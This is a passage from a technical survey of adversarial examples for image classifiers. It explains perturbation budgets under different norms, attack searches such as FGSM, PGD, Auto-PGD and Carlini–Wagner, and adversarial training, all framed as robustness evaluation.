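The value for CIFAR-10 under L∞ goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who in 2017 trained and tested networks with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, and with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST. They wanted the allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images, but the main text describes no test with people, and they left better measures of similarity to future research. Other early papers used different values. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 after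 rescaling the pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each value could move by up to a fifth of a standard deviation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* used a limit of 16/255 in its later experiments on ImageNet photographs, which is four times today's usual budget for that dataset.

Croce and colleagues adopted budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. They describe these as established thresholds, chosen so that the true label "should stay the same" for every ordinary input. This is an expectation about how people would label the images, so the networks' results can't confirm it. Scionis and colleagues call evaluation at a single ε arbitrary, partly because a different ε can change which model ranks higher.

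### Converting between norms

It is tempting to read the three CIFAR-10 budgets as the same amount of change in different units. They aren't. If k values all change by the same amount a, then

‖δ‖∞ = a, ‖δ‖₂ = a√k and ‖δ‖₁ = ak

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Here are some perturbations of such an image, with their size under each norm:

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
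| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Every value changes by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12.05 |
| 254 values change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| One value changes by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve values change by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| *Customary budget* | *0.031* | *0.5* | *12* |

Changing every value by 8/255 uses exactly the L∞ budget but is about 3.5 times the L2 budget and 8 times the L1 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 fits the L2 and L1 budgets but is about 16 times the L∞ budget. Changing twelve values from one end of their range to the other fits only the L1 budget. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, so a model's accuracy under one budget puts no limit on its accuracy under the other two.

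The L1 budget is strict for changes spread over the whole image. Even one brightness step everywhere comes to 12.05, slightly too much.

For an ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 values), changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1, twice the usual L2 budget, and an L1 size of about 2,361, which is 59 times the usual L1 budget of 40. Spread evenly, that L1 budget would change each value by about a fifteenth of a brightness step, which an ordinary image file can't store. If each change has to be at least one full step, the budget covers at most 10,200 values, or 7% of the image.

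The budgets don't scale consistently between the datasets either. Spread evenly over an image, the L2 budgets allow similar changes per value, 2.3 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet. But the L1 budgets allow about 15 times as much change per value on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet.

L2 and L1 sizes also depend on resolution. Replacing every pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doubles the L2 size of a perturbation, quadruples its L1 size and leaves its L∞ size unchanged, although the picture looks the same apart from its dimensions. An L2 or L1 budget for ImageNet is therefore incomplete without the image resolution.

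### Precision and measurement error as reasons for ε

Goodfellow and colleagues make the strictest argument for a particular ε, based on data precision. For an 8-bit image, it supports an ε of about one brightness step (1/255). It can't justify 4/255 or 8/255, because an ordinary image file can store changes of four or eight steps.

For MNIST, the same researchers gave a different reason for their much larger ε of 0.25. Nearly all the pixels are black or white, each roughly recording "ink" or "no ink", so they expected a classifier to cope with changes of up to 0.25 in either direction. They also remarked that people read the altered images without difficulty. This reasoning doesn't apply to photographs, where intermediate shades carry information.

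In physics, measurement error can take the place of visibility. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, developed a search for testing classifiers of particle-detector data. It measures a change relative to the uncertainty σᵢ of each input value:

η = (1/n) Σ ((x′ᵢ − xᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Suppose the uncertainty is 10% of each reading. Raising a reading of 50 by 10 is then a change of two standard deviations, which adds 4 to the sum. Raising a reading of 200 by 10 is a change of only half a standard deviation, which adds 0.25.

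The search minimises

η + β · (f(x′) − g)²

where f is the network's score for the class it originally chose, g is the score the search aims for (usually 0), and β sets the balance between the two terms. This is a version of the weighted sum, so it has no fixed limit on size. In place of ε, the researchers multiply all the uncertainties by a factor s, with s = 1 for the actual estimates. A larger s makes every change cheaper. Multiplying the whole expression by s² shows that s²β does the same job as c in Carlini and Wagner's formula.

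Flek and colleagues applied this to IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. An earlier analysis had used neural networks to pick out seven candidate tau neutrinos, with about 0.5 false candidates expected among them. One of the networks separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos. The researchers took the uncertainty of each recorded signal to be 10% of its size, and at s = 1 the search changed that network's classification of one of the seven candidates. Changing the other six required s ≈ 10, which would mean errors about as large as the signals, a level the experiment rules out.

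In simulations, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically changed class at s of about 1 or less, whereas true tau neutrinos needed much larger values. The one fragile candidate may therefore be false, which would fit the expected 0.5 false candidates, but a single event isn't enough to confirm this.

This approach gives ε a clear meaning, because a change counts as small if the detector could have produced it by error. But it depends on accurate error estimates. The 10% is a rough figure, applied equally to every pixel that recorded a signal, and the formula treats errors in different pixels as independent, though the researchers also give a version for correlated errors that uses the errors' covariance matrix. In another test, on particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider, the network took more than 600 different quantities as input. The researchers found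 the uncertainties in these quantities hard to estimate, so they set them all to 1 and acknowledge that s then has no physical interpretation.

### Sound and text

An audio recording is a list of numbers too, so any of the norms can measure a change to it. But how audible a change is depends on the sound around it. Faint noise that disappears under speech may be obvious in a pause. A common measure compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording in decibels:

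20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

A perturbation with a peak one hundredth as high as the recording's has a level of −40 dB relative to the recording. This measure adjusts for overall volume but not for when the noise occurs.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, since there is nothing halfway between two words. The numbers a program uses to identify words are arbitrary labels, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. One alternative is to count changed words, much as L0 counts changed values. Another is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

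Neither count tracks meaning well. Changing "The film was not bad" to "The film was now bad" takes one character edit and reverses the opinion, while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five and doesn't change it. A small budget is even less reliable at preserving the true class in text than in images, so testers often check separately that the meaning hasn't changed.

### When the budget is too large

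We assume that allowed changes preserve the true class, which limits how large ε can be. Part of that limit follows from geometry. Suppose two images from different classes differ by at most D in any value. The image halfway between them is within D/2 of both, so if ε is at least D/2, it is an allowed alteration of each. The classifier can give the halfway image only one label, which must count as wrong for at least one of the two originals. No classifier can then reach 100% robust accuracy.

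Under L∞, D is never more than 1, so a budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. With ten classes of equal size, no classifier's robust accuracy can then exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to question the 70% accuracy that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported at ε = 0.7. That earlier evaluation used only the fast gradient sign method, which evidently missed changes that were sure to work.

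People may be unable to recognise the class well before a perturbation is large enough to turn the whole image grey. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network still had quite good accuracy under L2 perturbations of size 4.5, and commented that changes this large could confuse even a person. If a perturbation turns one digit into another, a network that keeps the old label is wrong, but robust accuracy counts its answer as correct.

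*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail. It is too sensitive if a perturbation changes its prediction but not the true class, and too invariant if a perturbation changes the true class but not its prediction. If every perturbation within ε preserves the true class, failures of invariance can occur only beyond ε, so reducing one kind of failure need not increase the other. If ε is large enough to allow perturbations that change the true class, reducing one kind of failure conflicts with reducing the other.

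An example with a one-dimensional input x shows how robustness can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the true class is A below 0.55 and B above it. With ε = 0.1, a classifier that is robust at x = 0.5 must predict A everywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so it misclassifies 0.58. A classifier with the correct boundary at 0.55 would count as non-robust at x = 0.5. Reducing ε to 0.04 removes the conflict for this input.

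*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a similar effect in real classifiers, where MNIST models trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations became less robust to changes that alter the true class. This is more worrying because many researchers considered robustness on MNIST nearly solved, and the dataset's simplicity should suit norm-based defences. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that the classifiers it examined had a high error rate on the altered images when measured against labels given by people.

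*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied much larger changes by reversing the usual constraints. The perturbation's L2 size must be at least a set minimum, and the network must keep its original answer. Each step of the search lowers the loss for the original class, then moves the image away from its starting point if it has come too close. Even at an L2 size of 16, which is 32 times the usual budget and enough to turn CIFAR-10 images into coloured noise, the image network ResNet-18 kept the original labels with almost 100% confidence.

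Five people then tried to name the objects, giving 260 answers in total. They could also answer "cannot tell". For comparison, Borji included images with random noise of the same L2 size:

| L2 size | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 keeps the label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People correct, Borji's perturbations | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
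| People correct, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| Answers on Borji's perturbations | 40 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 12 |

At size 16, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The 8% figure comes from only 12 answers and has a confidence interval from 0% to 25%, but the fall from 88% is too large to be explained by the small sample. The sample is too small to show whether Borji's perturbations affect people differently from random noise.

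For that comparison, he relied mainly on another network, VGG-11, which the search had not used. At size 16, VGG-11 recognised 48.5% of the perturbed images and 14.5% of those with noise. By this measure, the search destroyed less of the picture than noise did, presumably because it had to preserve whatever ResNet-18 responds to. But VGG-11 is a rough substitute for a person, and at size 16 it did far better than the five people.

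An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against small perturbations kept its label under all of these large changes, just as an undefended network did. Robust accuracy within the usual budget therefore doesn't show whether a model changes its label when an object disappears.

The pilot also offers a little evidence about the customary budgets. People did about as well at an L2 size of 2.5 as on unaltered images, and 2.5 is larger than both the L2 budget of 0.5 and the 1.74 from changing every value by 8/255. But that comparison rests on 17 answers, and the search was designed to preserve the network's answer. A perturbation of the same size designed to change what people see could make them do worse.

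## Searching within a fixed budget

For a linear classifier, a simple formula based on the weights gives the most damaging perturbation within a budget ε. A neural network has no such formula, so the usual fixed-budget searches approximate the network's loss with a linear function that is accurate near the current point. They take the best step for that function, then repeat the process from the new point.

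### The fast gradient sign method

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input x. For a small δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so under L∞ the approximate problem is

maximise g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

This is the linear classifier's problem again, with g in place of the weights. The constraint limits each δᵢ separately, so the best choice is to move every value by ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method:

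δ = ε · sign(g)

It requires computing only one gradient. If the step takes a pixel outside the valid range, clipping it back still gives the exact solution of the approximate problem.

For L2, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. Clipping is no longer exact here, because it frees budget that other values could use.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the fast gradient sign method also solves the original problem exactly. The loss is curved, but it always rises as the margin falls, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unperturbed digits and 99% of the digits perturbed by one step with ε = 0.25.

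One step often works on deep networks too, although the approximation is rougher. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, the one-step method halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at the smallest ε tested, 2 brightness levels out of 255. But g describes how the loss changes near x, and the loss may behave differently at x + δ. If the loss is highest when one pixel changes by 0.03, and ε = 0.1, the method changes that pixel by 0.1, past the peak, and the loss may end up lower than it started.

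### Projected gradient descent

The basic iterative method, introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It also clips every pixel to the range that satisfies both the budget and the image format:

from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(255, xᵢ + ε)

With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 250 can move between 242 and 255. The researchers changed each pixel by 1 per step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That many steps is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its range.

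The search also has a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class that the network considers least likely. It was meant to produce more interesting mistakes on ImageNet, where an untargeted search can end with the network mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. In tests, the targeted version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.

Mądry and colleagues used the same kind of iteration from a random starting point. The method goes by the name projected gradient descent (PGD), although the steps go up the loss, not down. It works like this:

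1. Choose a random δ within the budget, and clip x + δ to valid values.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a step of size α, adding α · sign(g) to δ under L∞ or α · g/‖g‖₂ under L2.
4. Project δ onto the ε-region.
5. Clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Go back to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

The projections in step 4 are simple:

- L∞: replace each δᵢ with min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)).
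- L2: replace δ with δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

The L∞ formula moves any value of δ outside [−ε, ε] to the nearest end of that range. The L2 formula shortens δ to length ε without changing its direction. No allowed point is nearer to the original δ, because by the triangle inequality any z of length at most ε is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε away from it, and the shortened δ is exactly that far away. For example, δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an L2 length of 0.5. With ε = 0.25, the L2 projection halves it to (0.15, −0.2, 0, 0), while the L∞ projection gives (0.25, −0.25, 0, 0).

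Clipping in step 5 can't make the perturbation exceed the budget, because it only moves values back towards the original input. The order of steps 4 and 5 doesn't matter under L∞, but it can under L2. For example, suppose the input is (1, 0.5), the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.25. Projecting first gives (0.15, 0.2), and clipping then leaves (0, 0.2), which is shorter than the budget allows. Clipping first gives (0, 0.4), and projecting then gives (0, 0.25), which uses the whole budget. Both results are valid, but neither order always finds the nearest allowed point.

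Under L∞, the practical difference between PGD and the basic iterative method is PGD's random start. The clipping in the basic iterative method already projects the input back onto the allowed set, although Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe this projection as what distinguishes PGD.

### The four-feature example

Take the classifier with weights (4, −3, 2, 1) and an input that scores 0.5. Under L∞, the gradient signs of the loss are (−, +, −, −) at every point, so each step of 0.02 lowers the score by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Starting from the unperturbed input, the search goes as follows:

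| Step | Change to each feature before projection | Score without a budget | Score with ε = 0.04 | Score with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With ε = 0.04, projection undoes the third step. The score stays at 0.1, further steps return to the same corner of the ε-region, and the search fails. With ε = 0.05, projection halves the third step, the score reaches 0, and the label flips to "no".

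The search correctly finds no flip with a budget of 0.04, because the smallest perturbation that changes the classification has an L∞ size of 0.05. For a linear classifier, the loss has no other peak that the search could miss. On a neural network, a search can also get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a more damaging perturbation exists elsewhere in the ε-region.

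### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A search that starts at the original input needs at least ε/α steps to move a value to the edge of its range. From a random start, a value may have to cross the whole range, which takes 2ε/α steps. In the four-feature example with ε = 0.05, the worst start is the corner where every feature has moved the wrong way by 0.05. The score there is 1.0, and lowering it to 0 takes five steps of 0.02.

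But large steps can jump back and forth across a peak. If the loss is highest at a change of 0.03, steps of 0.01 from zero reach it exactly, while steps of 0.02 keep alternating between 0.02 and 0.04.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. They tested different numbers of steps and random starts on a network that they had trained to resist perturbations. An image counted as misclassified if any of the runs succeeded. Accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method. Under PGD it was lower:

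| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty starts of 40 steps each lowered accuracy more than one start of 100 steps, but required 800 gradients per image instead of 100. On a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20.

To see how much restarts could help, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ε-region, so the runs were finding many different local maxima with similar losses. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would find much higher ones.

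When the best perturbations barely change the label, a small difference in loss can decide whether a run succeeds. This could explain why 20 starts lowered accuracy on MNIST even though their losses were similar. Similar losses don't rule out a much higher, isolated peak, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Which loss to maximise

A search follows the gradient of its loss, and on a very confident model the gradient of cross-entropy can be useless. Write zᵢ for the score of class i and pᵢ for its probability. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

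−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. A small gradient wouldn't matter by itself, since the sign ignores its size. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero gives no direction to move in.

The gradient can be zero even when a model isn't robust. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 200 doesn't change its decisions. But if the original scores were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the strongest rival class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The computer stores the rivals' probabilities as 0 and the correct class's as 1, so the gradient is exactly zero.

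Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the defence's gradient was zero, so PGD barely worked. Dividing the scores by a constant made the search much more effective without changing any decision.

The obvious alternative is to maximise the negative of the margin:

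max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y

This loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient doesn't vanish just because the model is confident. But the size of the loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme rescaling could cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. Multiplying all the scores by 200 leaves it unchanged. The formula needs at least three classes.

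The choice of loss can determine whether a model appears robust. One CIFAR-10 defence had 93.52% accuracy on ordinary images. Its accuracy fell only to 89.48% under a search with cross-entropy, but to 0.00% under a targeted search with a version of the DLR loss.

Targeting a particular class also helps keep the cross-entropy gradient from vanishing when the model is confident of the correct class. If the model is almost certain of the correct class y, the gradient of the loss for a target class t is close to ∇z_y − ∇z_t, which need not be small. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, show that the gradient in a targeted search vanishes once the model is confident of the target class. By then the search has succeeded, but raising the model's confidence further is difficult.

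### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

With ordinary PGD, a tester has to choose a step size, and a poor choice weakens the search. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the ε-region, and reduces it when progress slows.

The program checks progress at fixed points in the run. The first check comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the previous one by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, the program halves the step size if either of these is true:

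- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

At the first check, for example, the first rule triggers a reduction unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second rule catches cycles, such as a search that raises the loss for three steps and loses all the gain on the fourth. That search satisfies the first rule because 75% of its steps raise the loss, but it makes no overall progress.

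After halving the step size, the program returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. This lets it explore the region in the early steps before improving on the best point in the later ones. Each update also uses momentum, combining 75% of the normal projected step with 25% of the previous move and then projecting again.

In a test on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, made by combining three step sizes with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with misleading gradients, on which a fixed step size of 2ε worked best. These are the average accuracies that remained, where lower means a stronger search:

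| Loss | PGD, best single setting | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the average by 4.4 percentage points, while keeping cross-entropy and switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8. On these networks, a bad loss weakened the attack more than a mediocre step size did. With PGD, the margin and DLR losses had similar averages, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Under L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

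### Training against the search

Mądry and colleagues put the fixed-budget search inside a training problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights and S the set of allowed perturbations. The average is over the inputs x and their correct classes y. The inner problem is to find the perturbation of each input that causes the greatest loss. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this perturbation causes little loss.

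For logistic regression, the inner problem has an exact answer. The worst perturbation lowers the margin m by ε‖w‖₁, so training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

With ε = 0.04, training would treat the four-feature input's margin as 0.1 instead of 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out this case in 2014. They trained deep networks to minimise an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after one fast gradient sign step.

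The inner problem has no exact answer for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues used PGD. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD with the current weights, then updates the weights using the loss on the perturbed images. With the 7 steps they used for CIFAR-10, every update needs 7 extra gradients, so training takes roughly 8 times the computation.

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so this update might not improve the network. Danskin's theorem shows that the update does move the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training in the experiments.

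Robustness from adversarial training depends on the quality of the inner search and the size of the network. A network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large ε learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces, but had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to give the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from ordinary images.

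In principle, if solving the min–max problem makes the loss low enough for every perturbation in S, none of them can fool the network. But PGD may miss the maximum, so a low loss under PGD doesn't guarantee this.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied min–max problems of this form in the 1940s, and *Learning with a Strong Adversary* later applied a version to neural networks with a one-step search. The 2017 paper used a stronger search and published its networks as a challenge for others to break. In 2020, Croce and Hein described PGD as the most popular gradient-based attack and wrote that the most robust defences relied on variations of the paper's training method.

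That success helped make the fixed-budget form standard. Training needs a perturbation for every image with a predictable amount of computation, and a search with a fixed number of steps within a fixed ε provides one. It was then natural to test a network with the same ε used in training. A search for the smallest change fits the formula less easily, because it returns a perturbation of a different size for each image and doesn't maximise the loss within a common limit.

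### Searching without gradients

A tester who can see a model's scores but not its weights can't compute the input gradient directly, but can estimate it. One method, natural evolution strategies (NES), evaluates the loss at random points around the current input and averages the directions to those points, giving more weight to directions where the loss is higher. PGD then uses this estimate in place of the gradient.

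Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested a method that keeps a group of candidate perturbations δ₁, …, δ_N. At each step, it computes a weighted average c, the consensus point, in which the j-th candidate has the weight

exp(β · L(x + δⱼ, y))

A larger β gives more weight to the candidates with the highest loss. With β = 2, a candidate whose loss is higher by 1 has about 7.4 times the weight. Every candidate then moves some way towards c, with random noise in proportion to its distance from c, and the program projects it back onto the ε-region. Candidates far from c therefore move more randomly, and the noise shrinks and the search settles as the group gathers around one point.

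The program has to project the candidates themselves. If it projects them only when it queries the model, they can move outside the budget, where many different candidates project to the same point and so have the same loss. The search then can't use differences in loss to choose a direction.

Roith and colleagues compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.05 and a query budget of 10,000. In targeted searches, both the consensus-based method and NES always succeeded, but the consensus-based method needed 494 queries on average and NES needed 1,823. In untargeted searches on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, successful runs averaged 417 queries for the consensus-based method and 1,388 for NES. For these searches, they reduced the number of values to search over by choosing the perturbation on a coarser grid and enlarging it to fit the image. In the harder targeted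 searches on ImageNet, the consensus-based method performed worst of the methods tested.

Gradient-free searches are useful even when gradients are available, because they can find perturbations that gradient searches miss. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks with Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. With 5,000 queries per image, it matched or beat both versions of Auto-PGD on all nine. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained was 90.57% accurate under either version of Auto-PGD and 88.56% accurate under Square Attack. The gap was much larger for one CIFAR-10 defence, which was 39.99% and 32.34% accurate under the two versions of Auto-PGD and 20.44% accurate under Square Attack.

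## Searching for the smallest change

A minimum-norm search can't rely on projection to enforce the constraint that the label must change, because projecting would mean finding the nearest input that the neural network misclassifies, which is the original problem. Researchers have therefore replaced this constraint with something easier to compute, beginning with a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss.

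### The first penalty method

For an image x and a target class t, Szegedy and colleagues minimised

c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where L(x + δ, t) is a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident of class t. They used L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients and uses the estimate to choose better steps. The version they used accepts box constraints directly, so every pixel stays in its valid range.

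Each run of L-BFGS solves the problem for one value of c. A line search then tries other values in an outer loop. If the perturbation changed the label, a larger c may give a smaller perturbation that still changes it. If it didn't, a smaller c puts more weight on misclassification.

Carlini and Wagner put their constant on the loss term instead, which reverses its effect. With the same loss and the same measure of size, a constant of 30 in one method corresponds to 1/30 in the other.

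For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that caused a misclassification. For 64 images on AlexNet, an image classifier, the average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square), or less than two brightness steps out of 255.

### Carlini and Wagner's method

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but changed the loss, the treatment of the box constraint and the optimiser. For the L2 norm they minimise

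‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where, with zᵢ as the score of class i,

f(x′) = max( (highest zᵢ over i ≠ t) − z_t, −κ )

The first term inside the outer brackets is how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class. When the confidence parameter κ is 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as the target class ties for the highest score, and after that only the size term matters. If κ is 5 instead, f keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake. The researchers used κ = 0 to measure distances, and higher values to make perturbations that also fool other networks.

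They chose f after testing seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases with random target classes. The loss based on scores always succeeded, while the same formula with probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were larger.

When the loss is based on probabilities, no single c suits the whole search. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost flat, so c has to be enormous before a first step reduces the weighted sum. Further on, the probability rises steeply, and with the same c, the size of the change has little influence on the search. One of the losses based on probabilities needed an average c of about a million. Scores change at a much steadier rate between an image and its adversarial example, so one value of c can balance the two terms throughout.

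To satisfy the box constraint, Carlini and Wagner describe each pixel by a new variable vᵢ:

x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever vᵢ is, and the program can search over v without limits. For example, v = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, v = 1 gives 0.88 and v = 3 gives 0.998. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite v, so *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library, includes a small rescaling of the pixels before the conversion.

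Clipping the pixels after each step also keeps them valid, but it interferes with optimisers that use momentum because it changes the point they continue from. Clipping inside the loss function avoids this, but a pixel can end up far outside its valid range, where the gradient is zero and so can't bring it back. With the best loss functions, the three methods gave fairly similar results.

### Finding the constant

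The four-feature classifier, with weights w = (4, −3, 2, 1) and a score of 0.5, shows what c does. The task is to minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0.5 + w·δ, 0)

While the score is positive, the minimum is at δ = −(c/2)·w, which gives a score of 0.5 − 15c. The score reaches zero at c = 1/30, where δ is the smallest change, in L2 norm, that flips the classification. A larger c gives the same δ, because the second term is already zero and going further would only make δ larger.

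A program that doesn't know the value 1/30 can find it by bisection. It tries the middle of an interval, then keeps the lower half after a success and the upper half after a failure. Starting from the interval 0 to 0.1:

| Round | c tried | Score at the minimum | Label flips? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | yes | 0 to 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.125 | no | 0.025 to 0.05 |
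| 3 | 0.0375 | 0 | yes | 0.025 to 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.03125 | 0.031 | no | 0.03125 to 0.0375 |

This only works if the upper end, 0.1, is large enough to flip the label. If no such value is known, a program can start with a low c and double it until the label flips. Starting from 0.01, it would fail at 0.02 and succeed at 0.04, and could then bisect between those two.

The first round found the exact answer here, so the later rounds added nothing. On a neural network they matter, because gradient descent doesn't solve the inner problem exactly, and a large c sends its early steps towards the easiest misclassification instead of the nearest. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, the search rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. This gave a perturbation within 5%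 of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

A later round of the search can do worse than an earlier one, so the pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* keeps the successful adversarial example closest to the original input across all values of c tried.

Repeating the optimisation for different values of c takes a lot of computation. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps of the optimiser Adam for each value, which required 200,000 gradients per image. Papernot and colleagues point out that fixing c makes the search faster, though the user then has to guess a good value.

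### The same idea under other norms

Replacing L2 with L∞ in the weighted sum works badly, because the L∞ size depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the size term penalises only the first. The next step may make the second change the larger one, and the search can alternate between the two without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. When all changes are below τ, they lower τ by 10% and continue from the current solution.

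The L0 attack runs the L2 search, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, and fixes that pixel at its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the search fails to find an adversarial example. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the corresponding gradient entry. Fixing the pixel with the smallest change instead resulted in 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

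On MNIST with random targets, elimination left an average of 16 altered pixels. An earlier method from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which adds pixels to the altered set instead of removing them, altered 45 or 56, depending on the version.

### DeepFool: repeated linearisation

The exact formula for linear classifiers suggests a way to avoid c altogether. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, approximates the classifier by a linear one at the current point, jumps to the boundary of the approximation, and repeats until the label changes. For a classifier with two classes and score s(x), each step under L2 is

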